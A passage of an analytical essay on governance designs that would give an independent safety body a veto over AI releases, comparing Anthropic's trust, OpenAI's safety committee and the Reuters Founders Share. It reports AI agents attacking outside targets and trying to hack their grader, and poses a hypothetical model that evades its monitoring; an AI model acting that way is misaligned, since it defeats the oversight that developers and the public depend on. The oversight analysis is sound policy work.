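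### Would the new statute cover a safety company?

By the time of the appeal, Delaware's legislature had responded to Laster's decision by amending section 122(18) in 2024. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) calls the decision the catalyst for the amendments. They did not apply to the Moelis case itself because they were not retroactive, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*.

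Section 122(18) allows a corporation to make governance contracts with its current or prospective stockholders despite section 141(a). The corporation can promise not to do something, or to do it only with the consent of a named person or body. The board sets the minimum payment or other benefit the corporation must get in return. A term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter or would be illegal if the charter contained it. The directors still owe fiduciary duties when they sign the contract and carry it out.

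A release veto is just the kind of promise the section permits, but a safety company that holds no stock in the lab, and does not plan to buy any, is the wrong counterparty. It could try to solve this problem in several ways:

- **Buy one ordinary share.** The section covers contracts with stockholders "in its or their capacity as such". A court might decide that a safety company with a single share was really contracting as a paid inspector. The company would also need an exception to its own ban on owning the lab's stock, although one share would hardly affect its judgment.
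- **Rely on someone else's contract.** A genuine stockholder could sign the contract with the lab, and the contract could name the safety company as the body whose consent the lab needs. The section does not require that body to own stock. The contract should also give the safety company its own right to sue, and stop the stockholder and the lab from changing the terms without it.
- **Use an ordinary service contract.** The safety company could argue that it is an outsider selling a service, like a lender whose loan comes with conditions. But a veto over a lab's main product goes closer to the heart of management than a limit on borrowing does.

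The second option fits the statute's wording best, but it depends on finding a willing stockholder. With an ordinary service contract, a narrow veto would be safer than a broad one. For example, a lab might agree not to release a model that crosses a stated threshold for dangerous capabilities until the safety company approves the model's safeguards.

### What a court could do about a broken promise

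If the lab released a model without the safety company's consent, in breach of a valid contract, damages would be a poor remedy. Damages normally compensate a claimant for its own losses. The safety company would have lost almost nothing, however great the danger to the public, so it might win only a nominal sum.

The contract could instead fix in advance what the lab would pay for a breach. Delaware courts enforce such clauses when the loss is hard to estimate and the amount is reasonable, but they don't enforce penalties. A payment of $500 million would be hard to defend as an estimate of the safety company's loss. It would also be less than three days' revenue for a lab with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

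The safety company would therefore need a court order to stop the release. The Court of Chancery can order a party to keep its promise, but it does not have to. The safety company would have to show that money would not adequately compensate it and that the order would not cause disproportionate hardship. Delaware judges often give weight to a contract clause stating that a breach would cause irreparable harm, although the clause does not bind them.

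The veto is also easier to enforce if it bars the lab from releasing a model without the safety company's written consent, because a judge then only has to check whether the consent exists. If the veto instead barred the release of an "unsafe" model, the judge would have to hear experts argue about what "unsafe" means.

A court can act within days in an emergency, but only if it hears about the release in time. The lab should have to give notice, perhaps 30 days before a release, and hand over its final test results with it. If the lab released the model early on its own servers, a judge could still order it to switch off access, but an order would come too late if the lab had published the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy. So a contract could reasonably set a longer notice period for releasing weights.

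None of this would stop the lab from using a dangerous model internally, unless the veto covered internal use too.

### Putting the veto in the charter

A lab could avoid many of these problems by writing the veto into its charter. Section 141(a) allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to other people, including non-stockholders. But the board and the stockholders can normally amend the charter together, so they could later remove an outsider's veto.

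A special share is harder to remove. Under section 242(b)(2), the holders of a class of stock can vote separately on any charter amendment that would harm that class's special rights. If the safety company held the only share in its class, the lab could not change the share's rights without the safety company's agreement. The share could carry a veto over releases but no dividends, so the safety company would gain nothing from the lab's success.

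A merger could still get around this protection because Delaware courts treat a merger as a different legal act from a charter amendment. A lab could merge into an empty company whose charter contained no special share. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court let preferred stockholders vote on a merger of this type because the company's charter covered harmful changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The terms of a safety share would need the same words. They should also cover the lab's affiliates, or the lab could transfer the model to a subsidiary and release it from there.

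### The Reuters precedent

When the news agency Reuters joined the stock market in 1984, it wanted to raise money without letting any one investor take control of its news. It issued a single special share, the Founders Share, to a separate body called the Reuters Founders Share Company. That company's directors, known as the Reuters trustees, were also its members, so neither Reuters nor its investors owned it. In that respect it resembled an orphan company.

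Reuters' constitution limited any one investor to less than 15% of the shares. If somebody tried to take control, the Founders Share would carry enough votes to defeat them. The trustees had to protect a set of principles, including that Reuters must never pass into the hands of a single interest, group or faction.

In 2008 the Canadian company Thomson acquired Reuters. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, would own about 53% of the combined business, more than three times the old limit. The trustees could have blocked the deal, but they waived the limit for Woodbridge, which agreed to support the principles. The combined company kept a Founders Share.

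The trustees may have been right. Reuters gained a larger and richer partner, and the share gave the trustees enough bargaining power to obtain promises from the buyer. But they allowed the kind of ownership the share was created to prevent. The directors of a safety company could face similar pressure if a lab said it would fall behind its rivals, or run out of money, without the next release. A deed could require the directors to publish their reasons for any waiver but could not make them refuse one.

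### Anthropic's special share

The main example of a special share at an AI lab is the Class T stock that Anthropic created for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that this stock would let the trust elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. It described the trust as a purpose trust under Delaware law that shares the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

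The trust has had that majority since February 2026. It elects four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the company's final prospectus. One of the four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust does not fully control its majority.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now choose new trustees by majority vote. Each serves a one-year term and can be reappointed without limit. When the company filed its final prospectus in November, one of the five seats was empty. The newest known trustee is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January.

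The trustees must notify the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board before making an appointment. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, according to Reuters in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Stock-exchange rules usually require such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over its board makes it a "controlled company". The notice gives management a chance to object, but the trustees still decide.

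The trust can lose its majority in practice if it leaves a seat empty. In loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author lists the directors as they stood in early October:

| Who elected them | Directors |
|---|---|
| Common stockholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred stockholders | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

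The vacancy had existed since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so for about five months the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but did not have one. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, the charter then in force would have let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break the tie.

Even a full set of directors would give the trust only indirect influence over a release. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, under the stock-market filing, the trustees can advise the company and choose directors but have no authority over daily management or strategy. By contrast, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article from just before the filing, described the trust as able to stop company decisions.

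The charter that loops examined also required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then ask its directors to intervene, or replace them if they refused. This process could stop a plan that takes months, but it might be too slow to stop a release due next week.

### The founders' and employees' shares

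Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 kept the trust's board seats but changed the voting structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
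| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders can fill those seats without anyone else's support. Selling more Class A stock does not dilute their 50.1% of the vote. If a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders, according to Popular AI.

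KSL reports that once most of the founders have left and their Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. An investor who bought a large stake would then need more than one annual election to replace the board. Until the board divides, the founders and the trust together choose every director.

### Who can override the trust?

The trust also has what critics call a kill switch, a rule that lets a large majority of stockholders change or remove its powers without the trustees' consent. (Whether a safety body should have one is a separate argument.)

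In 2023 Anthropic said it expected to make most changes to the trust by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. If the trustees refused, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could override them, which Anthropic called a "failsafe" for an experimental structure. The required majority would rise as the trust gained more seats, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

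The charter in force in early October 2026 contained no such override. According to loops, converting the Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. The author inferred that the override had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. That agreement also allowed Anthropic, and groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough, to sue to enforce the trust.

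The listing changed who can overrule the trust. The founders can now do so if the employees join them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing. Employees vote through their Class E stock, which has no financial value and votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz's summary doesn't give the size of the employee vote required, which matters a great deal. A bare majority of staff might follow a popular chief executive, whereas a requirement of 80% or 90% would let a fairly small group of worried employees protect the trust.

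The founders' share can also make an ordinary supermajority much weaker than it sounds. Imagine a lab with the same general vote as Anthropic but an override that depends on that vote alone. The founders would start with 50.1%, so they would need the following support from Class A:

| Override threshold | Class A votes the founders would need |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

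A separate vote for employees is better than that, because the founders cannot supply it themselves. It also keeps the decision away from Amazon and Google, which hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock but have only non-voting shares. But the power to override the trust now belongs to the people who run Anthropic and their employees, so the structure protects the trust better from outside investors than from the lab.

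KSL reports that if the Class T stock ever reached someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions require directors to balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. They leave the directors a lot of room to decide that a release is justified.

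### A share for the safety company

An orphan safety company could hold a share like Class T, but electing directors would be a poor use of it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The directors it has chosen include Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; Liddell, a former White House official; and a co-founder of Netflix. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. These directors may supervise a large company well, but a safety company would exist to examine models.

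A share with a narrow veto would suit the safety company better. The company could stop a release that failed an agreed test, while the lab would keep its own board and strategy. The share should also carry a right to information, since the veto is of little use if the safety company does not know what the lab plans to release.

Anthropic's listing gives some evidence that investors would accept such a share. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, even though a trust elects most of its directors and its founders control the general vote. In the private sale, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies bought stock with no general vote.

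But investors may have accepted the trust because they did not expect it to interfere. They might demand a much lower price for a lab's stock if an outsider could block its next model. The founders also kept control of the general vote, which suggests they would be reluctant to give anyone else a veto.

### OpenAI's controlling nonprofit

OpenAI gives its safety committee the direct power over releases that Anthropic's trust lacks. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit board used its control over the business to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, though he soon returned. After a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation received about 26% of the Group's stock and the sole right to appoint the Group's directors, whom it can also remove.

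OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. It reorganised the committee that September without him, under Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, reviewed the 2025 reorganisation before it went ahead. OpenAI agreed to several terms that strengthened the committee:

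- The committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the Group.
- It can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only the mission and not the stockholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the Group's. He may attend the Group's board meetings as an observer and receive its information.
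- OpenAI must warn Delaware's attorney general before it makes major changes to its governance.

This arrangement is formally much stronger than Anthropic's. The committee can stop a particular model, and the Foundation can dismiss directors who ignore the committee. The committee does not have to prove in court that a release would cause irreparable harm, or find a stockholder to sign a contract.

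The committee's weakness is its membership. When the reorganisation took effect, the Foundation's board consisted of the Group's entire board plus Kolter. The other members of his committee were directors of the business whose releases they reviewed. Delaware's terms gave the Foundation one year to have at least two directors who were not on the Group's board, and Kolter counted as one. The Foundation could meet that condition and still share a large majority of its directors with the company it controls.

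Shared directors know what the business is planning and can raise a concern long before a model is ready. But once the Group's board has approved a release, the Foundation could overrule it only if most of the same people changed their minds.

The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate, because a delay that reduced OpenAI's value would reduce the Foundation's own budget. At the time of the reorganisation, its stake was worth about $130 billion, which it planned to spend on health research and other causes. An orphan safety company that followed the rule against holding the lab's shares would not have this reason to hesitate.

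Outsiders cannot easily judge how the committee has used its power. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. If the committee never halts a release, it may be weak, or the company may be fixing problems early because it knows the committee could act. Outsiders could more easily tell which explanation was right if a safety company had to publish each decision, with sensitive details removed.

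An orphan safety company could also work within a structure like OpenAI's. The Foundation could hire it to test models and promise to halt any release the safety company rejected, unless the Foundation's board published its reasons for disagreeing. The directors would still make the final decision, as their duties probably require.

### How the bodies compare

The bodies with the most power over their companies are not the most independent of them. The orphan safety company in the table is the version with a share trustee, self-selecting directors and a rolling five-year fund.

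| Body | Ownership | Appointment and removal | Money | Information | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | A purpose trust owns its company | Meta chooses the trustees, who control members' contracts | Meta decides whether to add funds | Mostly what Meta supplies | Binding rulings on individual posts |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No owner | Trustees choose their successors, but founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic | Advance notice of certain major actions | Elects four of seven directors |
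| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Part of a nonprofit with no owners | The Foundation's board, which largely overlapped with the company's in October 2025 | The Foundation's wealth depends heavily on OpenAI's stock | The chair can attend company board meetings | Can halt releases |
| Reuters Founders Share Company | Its own directors were its members | Separate from Reuters' management | Its share carried no significant financial stake | Little need for inside information | Could block a takeover |
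| Orphan safety company (hypothetical) | A share trustee | Directors choose their successors | Five years' funding held on trust | Whatever access the contract or special share secures | None, unless the lab grants a veto |

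## Where does the comparison with a financing vehicle fail?

Suppose a lab has given an orphan safety company a veto over releases, and the lab wants to launch a new model in two weeks. The company's technical staff tested the model on 200 simulated tasks, and it evaded its monitoring program in 12. The lab ran 1,000 tasks of its own and saw this happen in four. The lab says the company's instructions pushed the model into the behaviour. The staff reply that the lab's tasks were too easy to bring it out. They ask the company's directors to use the veto to delay the release by 60 days while the staff build a better test.

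The case is invented, but an evaluator could easily face one like it. If each task counts as an independent trial, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 3% to 10% on the safety company's test and from 0.1% to 1% on the lab's. Chance can't plausibly explain such a gap, so repeating the same tests would not settle the argument, which is over which test better represents real use.

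The delay would also be expensive. A lab with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 takes in about $185 million a day. If the new model would raise that by 10%, waiting 60 days would cost the lab about $1.1 billion in revenue, almost 28 times the safety company's assumed annual budget.

The comparison with a financing vehicle fails in seven ways, and each of them affects what the directors can do about the 60 days.

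### The lab keeps the assets

In a financing deal, the orphan company owns the loans or the aircraft, whereas an orphan safety company owns its test results and a bank account. The lab keeps the model, the computers and the researchers, and it goes on trading under owners who want the model released. The model also stays on the lab's servers if the safety company's directors refuse consent.

A lab could narrow this difference by giving the orphan something the lab needs. The orphan might own the rights to the model and license them back on condition that the lab releases nothing without the orphan's consent. Or it might hold one of the two cryptographic keys needed to run a new model for customers on the lab's servers. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, suggest an industry-wide version. A government would set up an outside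 organisation to hold patents, copyrights and trade secrets, and AI companies could use them only if they had proper governance and committed to safeguards.

Any of these would give the directors more leverage during the 60 days. But a model is easier to replace than a pool of mortgages if the people who built it are willing to build another. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft hired him and his co-founder Greg Brockman to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft. The board controlled OpenAI but could not make its staff stay, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein have no doubt that many of the top researchers would have followed Altman if he had remained at Microsoft.

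The closest parallel to a financing vehicle would be an orphan lab, and DeepMind's founders tried to create something like one. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. DeepMind relied heavily on Google's money, so it had little bargaining power. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its research groups.

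A bank transfers its loans to an SPV because the SPV pays for them, but nobody was offering to pay Google for DeepMind's independence. A lab might be more willing to accept an orphan overseer than Google was to accept an autonomous DeepMind, but mainly because the overseer would take much less away from it.

### The directors have no script

The transaction documents specify what an SPV's directors must do, and many deals use a calculation to settle the hardest decisions. For example, if the value of the loans falls below a stated multiple of the debt, cash that would have gone to junior investors goes to the senior noteholders, without anyone having to judge whether the borrowers are in trouble.

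A lab and its safety company could try the same approach by agreeing to delay any model that evades monitoring in more than 2% of tasks. But in the 60-day case, the safety company's result is 6% and the lab's is 0.4%, so they would still disagree, now about whose test counts.

A list of dangers also goes out of date. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack into the "grader" that was scoring them. A contract drafted a year earlier might have covered customers who used a model for hacking, but not attacks by the developer's own agents. Similarly, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that legal thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed those models, although they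 were plainly among the most advanced.

Ball's answer is to agree on a process for handling problems without specifying the problems in advance. A safety company's contract could do this by letting the directors delay each model once, for up to 60 days, for any safety reason that five of the seven put in writing. They would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. During the delay, an evaluator both sides named in advance would run a new test. A lab could accept this more easily than an open-ended veto because it would know the most it could lose.

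The contract must still say what happens on day 61 if the experts haven't agreed, and structured finance doesn't help with this choice. If the release goes ahead unless the directors can show serious danger, the lab only has to keep the argument going for two months. But a cautious board can block the model indefinitely if it stays on hold until the lab proves it safe.

### The lab controls the evidence

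An SPV's trustees can inspect the bank accounts its income passes through, and its financial statements show most of what a noteholder needs to know, but a lab's financial statements show almost nothing about whether a model is safe. The directors in the 60-day case would need information that the lab holds: whether it tested the same version of the model, which safeguards were running, and whether it left any runs out of the 1,000.

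Putting people inside the lab would help. In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. The team would check that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks.

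Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

The first results show that an assessor may see much more than it can publish. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could help other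 AI developers move faster.

METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A safety company should have at least that right, and the contract could also let a neutral lawyer with technical advice decide whether each redaction was justified. Without these protections, the directors might have to announce a 60-day delay without being able to describe their reasons, while the lab explained its position in full.

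The lab's staff would also need a confidential way to reach the safety company. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff's concerns about model security went unheeded months before the Hugging Face attack. A board that hears only from managers might never learn of such concerns. Caputo made the same complaint about OpenAI's directors, who relied on safety groups whose membership the chief executive controlled.

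Even with complete access, the directors would find a model harder to interpret than a set of accounts. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. The directors might still be unsure what the evidence showed after 60 days with access to every file.

### Ways around the veto

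A sponsor that has sold its loans to an SPV can't also sell them to someone else, but a lab can copy a model in minutes and use it in many ways, only some of which look like a release.

| Way around the veto | What the lab could do during the 60 days | Contract term to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Put the model to work for its own staff | Treat any use outside a named test team as a release |
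| Affiliates | Transfer the model to a sister company, which launches it | Make the parent company sign, so that the veto binds the whole group |
| Partners | Let a cloud provider sell the model under another name | Ban any transfer until the partner accepts the same veto |
| Redefinition | Call the model an update to one already on sale | Apply the veto to any update that changes safety test results by a stated amount |

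The most serious gap is that the veto doesn't cover internal use. Amodei believes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. A lab could therefore fully comply with the veto by keeping its new model from the public for 60 days, and use the model during that time to develop a stronger one. If the safety company's test was right, the model would meanwhile be evading monitors inside the lab, with access to the lab's code.

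Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes what he calls speed limits on this kind of self-improvement. A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The delay is similar to the one in the invented case, but it covers research inside the lab as well as customers. A safety company could ask for the same rule by contract. The lab would object, reasonably, that its researchers find many of a model's faults by using it. Exempting a named test team of limited size is a workable compromise, but people would still argue about who counts as a tester.

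Redefinition will probably get easier. Ball observes that labs already change their models' weights almost every week, and that models may eventually learn continuously, which would leave no single finished product to approve. He concludes that rules should apply to the company and all its practices, not to one model at a time. A safety company would then have to watch the lab constantly, which would cost much more than testing a few launches a year.

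### Too few independent experts

An SPV can find directors easily, but a safety board needs directors who can tell whether a test of a model's behaviour is any good. Few people can, and many of them have worked for a lab, hope to work for one, or know people who do.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks the same standard might force METR to step aside.

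That standard may be too strict for a field this small. Anthropic's published criteria for its evaluators address financial ties, including by barring them from owning shares in the company they evaluate, and METR deserves credit for disclosing social ties. But Gyges is right that friendships can influence people who own no shares. In the 60-day case, a director may find it hard to tell a former housemate that the lab's tests were badly designed. Ties can also bias people against a lab. The lab might point out that the person who designed the safety company's test had left the lab after a quarrel, or had publicly called for its closure.

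Suppose three of the seven directors can question the test in detail, and two of those three have close friends on the lab's team. If those two step aside, the four directors from other fields must choose between the remaining technical director's opinion and the lab's.

The safety company could reduce the problem by splitting up the work. People with lab experience would run the tests, and a second team without such ties would check their methods. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a related distinction between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job. (Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assurance, and so has a commercial interest in demand for it.)

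Training more experts would help more, but it would take time. Labs also pay well and offer the most advanced models to work on, so the best of the new experts may not stay independent for long.

### Losses that nobody can repay

If a financing vehicle misses a payment, its noteholders lose money. They knew the risk, charged interest for it and agreed to bear any shortfall. The people whom a dangerous model might harm have not agreed to bear that risk, and a lab might be unable to compensate them.

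Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Take $500 billion as an illustration. If the delay costs $1.1 billion, it is worth having when it reduces the chance of such a disaster by more than this:

$1.1 billion ÷ $500 billion = 0.22%

The lab would do a different sum. If it could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, it would compare the cost of the delay with that amount:

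$1.1 billion ÷ $100 billion = 1.1%

A delay that cut the risk by half a percentage point would therefore benefit the public but look like a waste of money to the lab, even if the lab was sure to be sued and to lose. The calculation is crude because it treats the lab's lost revenue as the full cost to society and puts no value on lives. The probabilities are also guesses, and in the 60-day case the two sides would guess very differently. But the calculation explains why a promise to pay damages can't replace a veto.

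The lab could make some mistakes reversible by releasing the model in stages. For 60 days it might give access to a few hundred customers, watch them closely, and keep the ability to switch the model off. This would often be a sensible compromise, but it is least reassuring here because the disputed test suggests that the model can get past the program watching it.

Delay can do permanent harm too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If the new model would speed up medical research or help defend computer networks, some people will be worse off because of the 60-day delay, and the safety company can't compensate them either.

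### The missing noteholder

All the protections in a financing deal depend on someone being willing to refuse the deal. Investors won't buy the notes unless the SPV is separate, and the sponsor wants their money. Regulation gives investors another reason to insist on separation because, as Finnigan and Ward mention, a bankruptcy-remote structure can lower capital requirements.

An AI safety company protects the public, but the public lends the lab nothing. It therefore has no contract it could refuse to sign, and someone else would have to refuse on the public's behalf.

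| Who | What they could refuse | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | New capital | They profit from an early release |
| Lenders | Loans for data centres and chips | A competing lender may ask for less |
| Insurers | Liability cover | A rich lab can do without it |
| Business customers | Contracts for models released without consent | They want the newest model |
| Governments | Public contracts, legal protection or permission to release | They fear falling behind rival countries |

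Shareholders are poorly placed to play the role that noteholders play in a financing vehicle. Anthropic's shareholders knew about its trust when they bought stock, but nothing suggests they would have refused to buy without it. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy has more reason to fear a catastrophe than a fund that owns only AI companies, though it would still feel the cost of a delay first. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported in November that Anthropic had put off training its next model. But management chose that delay and decided its length.

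Lenders are a better match because they gain less than shareholders from taking risks. A lender gets back only its loan and interest, however well the new model sells, but may lose everything if a disaster ruins the lab. A bank could require the safety company's consent in its loan agreement, so that releasing the model on day 20 would put the lab in default, much as an SPV defaults when it breaks its promises. But the lender could waive the breach for a fee, since it would be protecting its own money and not the public. No lab is known to have borrowed on such terms.

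Insurers would have a similar motive if lawsuits became common. Duball reports that a class action accuses OpenAI of breaking computer-access law in the Hugging Face incident, and that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". An insurer might refuse to cover a model that the safety company had rejected. But the insurer would care about losses only up to the policy limit, which would probably be far below the cost of a catastrophe.

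### Trading oversight for legal protection

Ball proposes using the fear of lawsuits more directly. A government would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers that met a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from liability for damages in tort when customers misused their models. The government could authorise any number of certifiers, which would compete on cost, methods and technical standards.

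An orphan safety company could apply to be one of these certifiers. If it refused to certify a lab, the lab would lose something valuable, even without a contractual veto, so the lab would have a continuing reason to cooperate. This comes closer than most proposals to providing a substitute for the noteholders that a safety company lacks.

Ball's proposal would help less in the 60-day case than it first seems, because its protection from lawsuits covers misuse by customers, whereas the safety company is worried about what the model does on its own. The lab would face claims for that behaviour with or without a certificate. Competition among certifiers is another risk, because a lab that disliked the delay could look for a certifier that trusted the lab's tests. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they would have to work against a lab with $1.1 billion at stake. Protecting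 labs from lawsuits also removes some of the pressure that might have made insurers strict.

Business customers could act without any new law. Desai says that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed it and what the assessment covered and left out. Many companies already expect their software suppliers to provide a SOC 2 report, an auditor's examination of security controls. Desai describes a new scheme that combines such reports with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. If large customers insisted on the safety company's consent as well, a lab would hesitate to release a model without it. But customers mostly want to know whether a product is safe for them to use, and they may pay little attention to a remote danger to everyone, particularly if a rival lab is selling an equally powerful model that no one has delayed.

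### What governments have asked for

The American government has asked labs to accept outside checks but has not yet said what it would withhold from labs that refuse. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They promised to set up internal controls, give staff the power to deal with the risks they found, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent committee of the board review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

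The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
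| End of 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises |

The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies make a weaker commitment on the board committee than on the auditor, since they "will aim to" have the committee meet.

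A lab could go well beyond what the Accord requires by hiring an orphan safety company as its external auditor. It could also comply by hiring a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai criticises the Accord for not saying who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

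Desai also considers a dispute much like the 60-day case. An evaluator finds a serious security weakness in a model, and the developer contests the finding or tries to narrow the evaluator's task. Desai wants the evaluator to stand by the evidence and explain the risk clearly. The developer then decides whether to do more testing, fix the problem or restrict the release. Under the Accord, the dispute would go to a committee of the lab's own board, and the safety company would have no further say.

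### Could legislation fill the gap?

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed stronger rules. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments should play a larger role. According to The Decoder, the framework would give leading developers six months to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies would prevent developers from shopping for the most lenient one. The authorities could also block risky models.

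Amodei returned to the subject in November with five principles for legislation. They would place evaluators inside the labs, limit the speed of self-improvement, make labs assess the risks of their models, require tests and audits, and slow progress at the frontier enough for safety work to keep up.

Under a law like this, an orphan safety company could serve as the assigned evaluator, and a government agency could take the noteholder's role. In the 60-day case, the safety company would send both sets of results to the agency, which could forbid the release until the new test was complete. The lab could not respond by hiring another evaluator. The safety company would no longer need its own veto, and its independence would matter because the agency would rely on its evidence.

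The prospects for such a law are uncertain. Terry reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton thinks they could pass a bill (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). But Trump still opposes federal legislation and could veto it.

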